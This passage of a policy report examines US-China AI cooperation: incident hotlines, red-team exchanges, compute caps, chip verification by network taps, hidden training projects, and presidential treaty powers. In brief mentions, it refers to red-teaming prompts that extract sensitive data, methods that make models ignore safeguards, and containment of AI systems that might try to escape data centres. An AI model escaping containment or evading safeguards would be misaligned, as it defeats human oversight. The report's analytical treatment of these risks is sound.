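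The US State Department published the first three in its treaty series. The 1963 text is called a memorandum of understanding, as are the two from 2014. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes the 2014 memorandums as non-binding.

Legal force did not decide which arrangements worked. The 1972 agreement told captains what to avoid, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and naval officers from both countries met each year to review complaints. The 1998 agreement was equally binding but set up only consultations, and China cancelled its meetings in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Godek and Elmgren take the 1998 agreement as their model because its talks lasted for years and focused on a narrow subject. The cancellation shows that an unrelated dispute between the two countries can halt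 such talks.

Ruhl notes that an American national commission on AI proposed a version of the Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous systems, and that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has praised the original. Its rules would adapt well to drones and robot ships, whose movements the other side can see. But an AI agent inside a hospital's servers may go unnoticed for days, so the victim could not complain about bad behaviour as a ship's captain can.

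### The call China did not take

The two countries agreed in February 2008, after years of negotiation, to set up the Defense Telephone Link. The Americans thought the link was meant for events like the one in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had entered its airspace. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the link, but Wei refused the call. China's Defence Ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

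China has repeatedly been slow to respond to the United States during crises. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China's leader Jiang Zemin did not take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador.

Freeman and McFarland think Beijing sees hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make the United States more willing to take risks near China. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain an advantage, which quick reassurance would give up. Chinese officials below the top also cannot speak to a foreign government until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. This restriction is a serious problem for Karson and Koh's choice of the Cyberspace Administration, which they made partly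 because the agency could send a notice to experts without first going through the political hierarchy.

Written messages might avoid some of these problems. Freeman and McFarland cite another proposal by Ruhl, for a text line on which an official can acknowledge a message without replying to it. A junior officer could then confirm that Beijing had received a warning while the leadership took time to decide on an answer.

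The link did work in the autumn of 2020, when China feared an American attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Unofficial talks between experts, known as Track II, had helped alert the Pentagon to China's fears. Milley was offering information that China badly wanted, whereas in 2023 China had been embarrassed and stood to gain little by talking.

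The worked example resembles the 2020 call, since Washington would be offering China the means to protect its hospitals. If a Chinese AI agent broke into American servers and Washington called to demand an explanation, Beijing might well react as it did in 2023. Two calls are limited evidence, but they suggest that the incident channel would work better when a country reports its own incident than when it asks about the other's. The agreement could take advantage of this by requiring the country where the model was running to send the first message.

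### Comparing tests without revealing secrets

According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), the dialogue is also meant to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them. Neither country has settled on how to test for extreme risks. ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) summarises Daniel Castro's argument that the two countries can compare testing methods without adopting the same laws.

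Singer would start with red teams, which are groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem before release. American and Chinese testers could discuss how to organise such a team, but he would not let them reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from a model, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Sharing test results, which he does not discuss, is also risky, because a rival could learn where a model is weak from a low score, or what the other side can now do from a high score on a hacking test. He wants Washington to work closely with AI companies so that officials do not give away trade secrets or security information by mistake, but to remember that the companies have their own interests.

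The fullest case for a modest exchange is *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government should explain how it finds and reduces a few technical dangers, then adopt whatever it finds useful from the other, without any negotiation over AI risk. The exchange would begin with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure.

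They argue that a negotiation invites trades. If China gave up something for safety, it would expect something back, most likely chips, and the talks would fail as they did in Geneva. If each side acts for its own reasons, neither has a concession to trade or needs to verify what the other does. They cite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model because neither government made human control conditional on the other's promise. Their agenda would therefore exclude export controls, Chinese access to the most capable American models, and any pressure on China to stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and alter.

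Other proposals go further than the Brookings approach. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes for agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines in areas such as cyber operations and model theft. The Brookings approach is the easiest of these to start, but it can do little when a government believes a precaution would make it lose its lead. A good presentation will not persuade that government to take the precaution, and without a negotiated exchange its rival has no way to share the burden.

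### Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists

After the May summit, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Xiao considers this the most promising area for early cooperation. The two governments could name types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection, draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and work together against fraud. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests a working group that begins with exchanges of information that require little of either side and moves on to closer cooperation.

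American developers already exchange such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Information Sharing Incident Reporting and Incident Response Frontier AI Risks* lists the kinds of information members share: weaknesses in models, threats against them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Governments could exchange warnings in the same categories, for example about a new way to make a model ignore its safeguards. They would be slower to share the names of suspects, because a name can expose the informant or intercepted message it came from. Each side would probably also wait to share a method that still works until its own companies had blocked it, because the warning would show how to use it.

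Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Beijing came to the New York talks despite the distillation dispute, but it may still want calm before it shares anything useful.

Open models are harder to keep from criminals. Almost all of China's models are open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, so anyone can download them. American companies can keep a dangerous model on their own servers and refuse suspicious customers, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos to selected organisations, none of them Chinese. A protocol on keeping models away from criminals would therefore require little change from those American companies, but Chinese companies might have to change how they do business. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's foreign intelligence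 service as warning that "released models cannot be recalled". If Chinese companies keep releasing open models, the most useful thing the two countries could share is a reliable way to find dangerous abilities before a model is released.

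## What would an agreement to limit AI development require?

An agreement to limit AI development would go further than an incident channel by requiring each government to stop its own companies from training certain models. Each government would want proof that the other had done the same. Nothing the two governments published in 2026 contains such a limit. Researchers outside government have worked out what such an agreement would require, and two proposals are especially detailed.

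Both proposals aim to delay superintelligence, which in this debate means AI substantially smarter than humans at every intellectual task. (The White House uses the term for AI in general.) They stem from a fear that companies will build it before anyone knows how to control it, and that humanity could lose power over its own future or die out. People who think such systems are decades away, or will be easy to control, have little reason to accept the sacrifices either proposal would require.

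### A ban on large training runs

The stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI.

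The draft limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in a training run. It bans new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and requires neither for smaller ones. The ban would immediately stop DeepSeek and OpenAI from training new models on the scale of some they have already trained. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, but they would let the parties change them.

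The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that analysts use as a unit for adding up chips of different speeds. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many university laboratories as well as the large companies. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible round figure, the owner of an unmonitored 16-chip cluster could reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴.

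An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Each would also verify the other's compliance independently, because neither trusts the other enough to rely on shared findings. Other countries would have to join too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Members would use sanctions and visa bans to press other countries to join and, if necessary, would disrupt the AI projects of those that refused.

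Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such an agreement the world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might expose sensitive information, and the United States would give up its lead. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, and they describe a series of smaller steps towards it.

### A pause followed by slower development

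The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In its year-by-year scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but gives it at most a one-in-five chance of happening.

In the story, American companies are close to handing AI research over to AI systems, which would improve their successors faster than people could follow. An alarmed US president proposes a deal to China in 2029. Both countries declare their compute and pause all new training, while existing models stay available to customers. In an unofficial *Executive summary*, the companies resume training after long negotiations, on condition that they publish their algorithms and training methods. They keep the model files secret, because a hidden project could use them and criminals could remove their safeguards.

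In the scenario, the two governments start raising a shared limit on AI capabilities in the early 2030s. They stop again in the middle of the decade, when AI matches the best human experts, and use huge numbers of these systems to research how to control smarter ones. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* that safety at this stage would depend mainly on secure data centres that the systems could not escape from, since researchers might not yet be able to trust the AI's motives.

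Under Plan A, Washington would write the rules for OpenAI and Beijing would write them for DeepSeek, provided each had the legal power to do so. There would be no global regulator, but each government could check what the other's companies were doing. Kokotajlo said in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the deal should also be reversible. The world would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times more compute than before. The scenario therefore puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could reach them. If the deal broke down, each owner would destroy its machines rather than let the other side capture them.

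The two proposals differ mainly over how long an agreement can last. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-run shutdown might well collapse within about a decade, and it wants to use that time to learn from more capable systems. It acknowledges that MIRI's approach would be better if a shutdown could hold, or if those systems would be too dangerous to study.

### Counting the chips

Both proposals depend on counting the thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. Verification would begin at the factories that make them. Alexander names Nvidia and China's Huawei among the few designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few manufacturers. The two governments would order these firms to ship only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to the other's factories.

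Officials would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. Investigators would trace the rest through manufacturers' sales records. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Both figures are projections, and nobody has tried such a count between hostile states.

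MIRI's draft adds checks that do not rely on company records. Police and intelligence agencies would look for unexplained power use, study public sources and encourage whistleblowers. The parties could also demand a challenge inspection, a visit to a site the other side has not declared.

The owners would move the chips they had found to declared sites. Foreign inspectors would check the machines there against the declaration, install monitoring equipment and return to confirm that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

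### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors would need to know how chips are being used as well as how many there are, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. MIRI would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. It hopes that tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips will later replace most visits and let owners use the chips more freely.

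An alternative is to monitor every cable between a cluster and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes doing this with network taps that hash the traffic, producing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The data centre's owner keeps the data, and the other country receives only the fingerprints.

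Later, the foreign auditors choose some records at random, and the data centre's owner must produce data that match the fingerprints. A secure computer reruns the declared model on the recorded inputs. If the outputs differ from the recorded ones, the data centre was being used for something its owner had not declared.

Auditors could keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of records. If a company hid forbidden work in 500 records and the auditors checked one record in a hundred, the chance of missing all 500 would be about 0.7% (0.99^500). The company could not alter the chosen records without being detected, because it would have handed over fingerprints of all the records before it knew which ones the auditors would pick.

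Companies and armies could object that the inspections would expose their secrets. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the auditors need never see the data, because the owner would enter it into a sealed environment that releases only a result in an agreed format, such as "match" or "no match". If engineers can build this environment, it should protect the traffic data, but not what inspectors notice while walking through a building. Dave Friedman, a critic of Plan A, points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both sides would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the other government's promise not to use visits for spying. MIRI lists such leaks among the drawbacks it would accept.

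An agreement could also threaten the privacy of ordinary users. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, warns that under Plan A governments could read almost anything that people ask an AI. It says the scenario reserves only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for services that firmly guarantee not to store conversations. That would be 0.05% of the compute the scenario assumes for 2029. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the chip rules with those for addictive medicines in the United States, where factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspection. The comparison is fair for chip sales but has little bearing on private conversations. One of the scenario's authors replied to the critique more convincingly that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private. The authors could therefore reserve more compute for private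 services.

### Which of these methods exist?

Governments already know how to audit factories, recruit informants and visit declared sites. The equipment for checking what chips do is much less mature.

| Method | What it would establish | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing chip factories and sales records | Where new and existing chips went | Usable now; no one has tried it between rivals on this scale |
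| Visits to declared sites | Whether the machines match the declaration | Possible now; detailed procedures for AI sites are missing |
| Network taps and re-running of samples | Whether chips did the declared work | Small pilots; hardware problems remain |
| Tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips | Whether chips are training or serving customers | Needs development |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a calculation is correct, without revealing its data | Not yet mature enough to rely on |
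| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Whether undeclared chips or projects exist | In use for other purposes; never certain |

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes one of the pilots, in which the hardware design firm is testing taps and recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists problems to solve before anyone could fit taps throughout a data centre, including whether the optical signal stays strong enough after a tap splits it and whether factories could make enough taps in time. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

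Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, but this looks optimistic. According to *Fides*, an open-source test project, Amodo reviewed 17 pieces of engineering work that the approach needs and rated only four as active. Most of the others had not started or were behind schedule. Kokotajlo expects the first hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre, so money is a smaller obstacle than time and skilled engineers.

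The verification methods also suit MIRI's terms better than Plan A's. MIRI would limit computation, which an auditor can measure. Plan A's shared ceiling limits what a model can do, so checking it requires tests that both sides accept and that a model cannot cheat on. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) covers both kinds of claim, from the size of a computer cluster to the results of safety tests.

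Limits on weapons would be even harder to verify. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable approaches for some AI agreements but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields. Drones also do not stay in a declared building, so the pledge on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen would be much harder to verify than a limit on training.

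### How large could a secret project be?

Equipment in a declared data centre cannot find chips that a government has hidden elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues say that their method does not address undeclared compute. This leaves the question of how much compute a state could hide and what it could do with it.

Plan A includes a branch in which China signs the deal but runs a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. According to the authors' reply to a reader, the world would have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. The secret project would therefore have about 0.25% of the world's compute, equal to about 0.5% of the compute used for AI research.

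No single company would own all the research chips, so a comparison with one laboratory is fairer. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, speaking for Plan A's authors, said that a hidden project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. If that ratio applies to the 500,000 chips, a leading laboratory had about 15 million. A training run that took the laboratory three months on all its chips would take the hidden project seven and a half years.

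The figure of 500,000 is optimistic. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the compute China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and did so competently. The 80% confidence interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The table applies these estimates to the same training run.

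| Hidden compute | Share of 200 million | Time for the laboratory's three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (low end) | 0.1% | About 19 years |
| 500,000 (the scenario's branch) | 0.25% | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 million (median) | 0.75% | 2.5 years |
| 2.8 million (high end) | 1.4% | About 16 months |

This is simple division, and real research is more complicated. A project needs many experiments as well as one large run, which would slow it further. Its chips would also wear out and be hard to replace. But it could save time by copying whatever the open laboratories published.

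In the fuller model, a secret project has about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. Alexander says such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The arithmetic makes his estimate believable for a project with 500,000 chips. At the high end, where a training run takes little more than a year, his estimate depends heavily on intelligence agencies finding the project or on how quickly its methods improve.

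### Better methods need fewer chips

The table assumes that training methods don't improve, but researchers regularly find more efficient ones. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, to take an illustrative figure, the same result would need 1/27 as much compute after three years. That would make up for nearly all of the secret project's thirtyfold disadvantage.

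Alexander accepts that no agreement between distrustful states can work once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous model, because anyone could hide a few machines. He takes this as a reason to finish the work within a few decades. MIRI's thresholds have the same weakness, since a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2035 would be more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

MIRI's draft agreement would ban research on better training algorithms and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. These checks would be far weaker than counting chips, because developing an idea doesn't require a large power supply that inspectors could detect.

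Plan A is meant to make most progress come from extra chips, which inspectors can see, and to slow the search for better methods. A company that must publish a discovery gains less from it, so it has less reason to pay for the research. Regulators could also ban a method that looked dangerous. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge, mainly to delay superintelligence. The reader argued that researchers who share their insights freely speed one another up and might find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware. Another reader pointed out that if only the two governments knew an efficient method, each could still use it without the other's knowledge. Publishing the method would not prevent this cheating either.

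Publication may not discourage research as claimed, because a company could still profit from being first. One of the scenario's authors reportedly conceded on a podcast that discouraging research would depend mostly on regulation. A reader doubted that officials could regulate it effectively, imagining a 200-person agency swamped by complaints while companies copied a risky technique from abroad. The reader preferred to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, arguing that governments are better at controlling machines than ideas. The authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but they worried that even 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a real advantage if few others existed.

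### Signing in order to slow a rival

Plan A argues that secret projects are not worth attempting because they would probably fail. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could sign the agreement, run a slow secret project and still gain, even if the project was unlikely to succeed, because the agreement would hold back the United States.

This objection holds. A secret project would be unlikely to win the race, but a government might still try one. Kokotajlo partly answers the objection elsewhere in the plan, arguing that Chinese progress draws heavily on American progress, so slowing American development would also slow China's. The United States could therefore accept some cheating if it feared superintelligence more than it valued its lead. But the agreement would be a bad deal for a president who mainly wanted to stay ahead.

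Friedman thinks the terms themselves make agreement unlikely. China would get access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. The dispute is about who should benefit, so better monitoring cannot settle it.

### Who would settle disputes?

Plan A describes how the two sides would detect a dangerous experiment but says little about how they would decide whether to ban it. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators disagree. The American president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

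*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this half an agreement. Governments usually sign treaties to replace such contests with a procedure, and would want one even more when each could wreck the other's data centres. An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design. The author considered even this loose arrangement better than an open race, but did not propose a procedure.

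Threatening to destroy compute is more dangerous when violations are hard to confirm. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but a forbidden advance in AI might be visible only to experts, who may disagree about what it is. Friedman adds that exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. Canada and Mongolia might also object to hosting them.

He would start with narrower obligations: notices between the governments, limited visits to declared civilian clusters, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities, and outside arbitration of disputes. Kokotajlo has also moved towards smaller steps. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He gives the example of requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and development.

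## Can the President commit the United States without Congress?

A US president could commit the country to an AI incident channel alone, but would almost certainly need Congress for a binding limit on training runs like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Commitments between these two are harder to judge. The Supreme Court has never ruled on an AI agreement, so lawyers must reason from cases about bank deposits, hostages and insurance policies.

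Four sample commitments show how much depends on what the President promises:

- Commitment A, an incident channel: each government must notify the other of serious AI incidents.
- Commitment B, a human-control pledge: humans decide on any use of nuclear weapons and on major military action.
- Commitment C, a weapons cap: neither side may hold more than an agreed number of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.
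- Commitment D, a compute cap: no private company in either country may train a model with more than an agreed amount of compute.

The two governments have announced a plan for an incident channel, and Treasury Secretary Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed on something like the human-control pledge. The two caps are only proposals.

### Three routes to a binding agreement

The Constitution describes only one way for the federal government to make an international agreement, the Article II treaty. A treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, which is 67 votes if all 100 attend. The House of Representatives has no vote.

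The framers deliberately made this Article II procedure hard. In the 1780s the northern states wanted a trade treaty with Spain that would have given up American demands on the Mississippi River. The southern states were able to block it because a treaty then needed the assent of nine of the thirteen states. Michael Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, writes in the Heritage Foundation's *The Treaty Clause* that this experience encouraged the framers to keep a supermajority requirement, so that a bare majority could not trade away another region's interests. A deal that slowed Californian AI companies in return for Chinese purchases of Midwestern soybeans would raise a similar worry.

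A congressional-executive agreement needs only ordinary majorities in both houses, before or after the President makes it. Opponents in the Senate can usually hold up a bill until 60 senators vote to end debate, so in practice it needs 60 votes there rather than 67. Congress has approved every comprehensive US free trade agreement this way, nearly all of them under "fast-track" rules that guaranteed a vote without amendments or delaying tactics. The law behind those rules expired in July 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). An AI agreement probably would not have qualified for them anyway.

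A sole executive agreement needs nobody's approval but the President's. The same is true of a political commitment.

| Route | Who must approve | How often the United States has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | 702 from 1939 to 1989, against 11,698 executive agreements of all kinds |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, before or after | 88.3% of executive agreements from 1946 to 1972 rested at least partly on a statute |
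| Sole executive agreement | The President alone | 5.5% of executive agreements from 1946 to 1972 |
| Political commitment | The President alone | Frequently |

The remaining 6.2% of executive agreements in that period carried out existing treaties. The totals for 1939 to 1989 come from a State Department count in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments*. That article is an extract from a draft summary of US foreign relations law that the American Law Institute prepared for its 2026 meeting.

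These counts can mislead because they include trivial agreements alongside important ones. Justia's *International Agreements Without Senate Approval* recounts that in 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told senators the NATO treaty alone had produced about 10,000 executive agreements, and joked that every new latrine required one. Congress also may not have seen the text of an agreement that rests "partly on a statute". Often it had passed only a general law, which the President's lawyers later read as permission.

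Even so, presidents rarely claim to act without any permission from Congress. One former legal adviser to the State Department calls true sole executive agreements "extremely rare". Congress has apparently passed no law that authorises an AI agreement with China, so a president who wanted a binding one today would have to read a general statute broadly or rely on the Constitution alone.

### How courts judge a president who acts alone

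The Supreme Court's usual test of presidential power comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had ordered the government to seize many of the country's steel mills to keep the army supplied during the Korean War, and the Court ruled against him. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which later courts have generally relied on more than the majority's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President’s Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025).

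Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them. If Congress has authorised an action, the President's power is at its maximum and a court will presume the action is lawful. If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the action falls into a "zone of twilight", where the result depends more on events than on theory. If Congress has forbidden it, the President's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the President can win only by using a power the Constitution gives to the President alone.

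Silence from Congress often helps the President. The Supreme Court has treated broad statutes in related areas, years without protest, and failed bills to restrict a presidential practice as signs that Congress accepts it. If presidents made a string of AI agreements and Congress did nothing, a court might eventually count that inaction in the President's favour. No such practice exists yet, and the Court has refused to find acceptance where the executive branch itself called an action unprecedented.

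### Five cases on executive agreements

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet Union under an agreement that gave the US government the Soviet government's claims to Russian companies' assets in the United States. The US government then sued to collect money that had belonged to a Russian metal company. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937) the Supreme Court held that the President could make this agreement without consulting the Senate and that state law could not block it. In *United States v. Pink* (1942) the Court extended the reasoning to the New York branch of a Russian insurance company, holding that the agreement overrode New York's own policy on foreign confiscations.

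The holdings in *Belmont* and *Pink* are narrower than their sweeping language about presidential power. Both cases concerned money claims that the President settled while recognising a foreign government, and recognition is closely tied to the President's constitutional role in receiving ambassadors. The losing side in each case relied on state law, and no one argued that Congress had forbidden the agreement.

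President Jimmy Carter ended the Iran hostage crisis with an agreement to remove American claims against Iran from US courts, and President Ronald Reagan then suspended the lawsuits. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court found that a statute allowed the President to cancel court orders freezing Iranian assets and to transfer those assets. No statute allowed him to suspend the lawsuits, but the Court upheld the suspension because presidents had settled such claims for generations and Congress had gone along.

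*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) also involved a state. The Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance policies because it conflicted with the approach in an executive agreement with Germany. The justices said that valid executive agreements can override state law just as treaties do. By analogy, a valid AI agreement with China might displace a conflicting California AI law, but it would not necessarily give Washington a rule to enforce against companies.

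In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the President could not make certain treaties enforceable in American courts without Congress. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of a group of Mexican citizens, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor. The treaties behind the judgment bound the United States internationally, but they were not "self-executing", meaning that courts could not enforce them until Congress passed implementing legislation. The Court also described *Dames & Moore* as a decision about "a narrow set of circumstances", the settlement of civil claims.

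A president can therefore take on an obligation to another country under international law that no American court will enforce. The Constitution makes treaties "supreme Law", but Justia's *The Domestic Obligation of Executive Agreements* notes that agreements resting on presidential power alone arguably lack this textual basis. The gap matters a great deal for limits on what private companies may do, but hardly matters for an incident channel, since officials who answer to the President would carry it out.

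### The broad and the narrow view of presidential power

The five cases leave open what a president may promise alone, apart from settling claims. The executive branch takes a broad view of this power. In its manual, the State Department claims authority from the President's roles as the nation's representative abroad and as Commander in Chief, and from the power to receive ambassadors and recognise governments.

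History gives this view some support. In 1901 President William McKinley accepted the protocol that settled the Boxer conflict between China and the intervening powers, without consulting the Senate or Congress. In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt gave Britain fifty old destroyers in exchange for leases on naval bases, while the United States was still formally neutral. Attorney General Robert Jackson defended the destroyer deal, twelve years before the steel case. As Justia's *Executive Agreements on the Sole Constitutional Authority of the President* recounts, Jackson relied heavily on the President's inherent powers but in the end also claimed that Congress had allowed the deal by statute.

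Ramsey defends the narrow view. The Constitution forbids the states to make treaties but lets them make an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents, so it recognises a class of agreements lesser than treaties. Ramsey accepts that the President may make these alone, but only if they are of minor importance, since otherwise a president could evade the Senate whenever its consent looked doubtful. *Presidential Power over International Law* (Hathaway, 2009) reaches a similar position by different reasoning, arguing that the President is necessary but rarely sufficient for making international law.

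The narrow view fits the Constitution's text better, but presidents' conduct since about 1900 fits the broad view. Courts have given long-standing practice a lot of weight, which favours the broad view on diplomacy and military arrangements. The broad view has less support on promises about what American companies may build at home, because there is much less presidential practice in that area.

Some scholars also doubt that Congress can replace the Senate's two-thirds vote with ordinary majorities. Laurence Tribe of Harvard argued in 1995 that the treaty procedure is exclusive. The Justice Department rejects this view, and the question is practically settled for trade agreements. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement claimed that it was void without a two-thirds vote, a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2001 because it raised a political question, which courts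 leave to Congress and the President.

### The statute on limiting arms

For military AI, a federal statute limits what the President can do alone. Under 22 U.S.C. § 2573(b), any action that would "obligate" the country to accept "militarily significant" cuts to or limits on "the Armed Forces or armaments of the United States" requires either an Article II treaty or a further Act of Congress.

The rule dates from the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961. The older wording covered any limit on forces or armaments. Congress added "militarily significant" in 1994, which left presidents free to accept minor limits, but the section does not define the phrase. Congress later extended the prohibition to US forces and weapons in outer space. The text was still in force in March 2026, according to the U.S. Code's *Policy formulation*. No court or government lawyer appears to have published an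 opinion applying it to AI.

#### Are AI models and chips "armaments"?

An autonomous drone that carries missiles is plainly an armament, and the software that picks its targets is part of the weapon. A general-purpose model that writes both legal briefs and attack software is harder to classify.

A neighbouring section of the same law suggests that "armaments" does not cover civilian technology with military uses. Section 2576, which concerns the programmes that agencies must consider when arms control is at stake, lists "armaments, ammunition, implements of war, or military facilities" in one paragraph and "technology with potential military application" in another. Congress would hardly have needed the separate phrase if it had thought that "armaments" already covered such technology. This evidence is not decisive, because the second paragraph also mentions "weapons systems", which surely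 overlap with armaments.

The words "of the United States" are probably more important. Chips that OpenAI rents and models that Anthropic trains belong to companies, and nobody would ordinarily call them armaments of the United States. If the Pentagon trained a model in its own data centre to coordinate drones or break into enemy networks, the statute would be much more likely to apply to a limit on that model. Section 2573(b) most naturally covers AI that the armed forces use as a weapon or as part of one, but not the commercial AI industry. This is an inference from the wording, and a determined opponent could argue that a country's whole stock of advanced chips is now a military asset.

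#### Does a political commitment "obligate" the United States?

A political commitment creates no legal obligation, so the word "obligate" seems not to cover it. Cold War practice supports this reading. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have limited each superpower to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, with no more than 1,320 missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. The United States never ratified it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and then Reagan agreed to comply anyway as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and the United States abandoned this political commitment only in 1986.

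For several years, two presidents of different parties accepted numerical limits on the country's most powerful weapons without a ratified treaty or a new statute, even though the older wording was stricter than today's. The precedent is weaker because SALT II was a signed treaty that had once been on its way through the Senate, and because no court tested the arrangement. But it is good evidence that both presidents considered such limits lawful.

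#### Can Congress bind the President this way?

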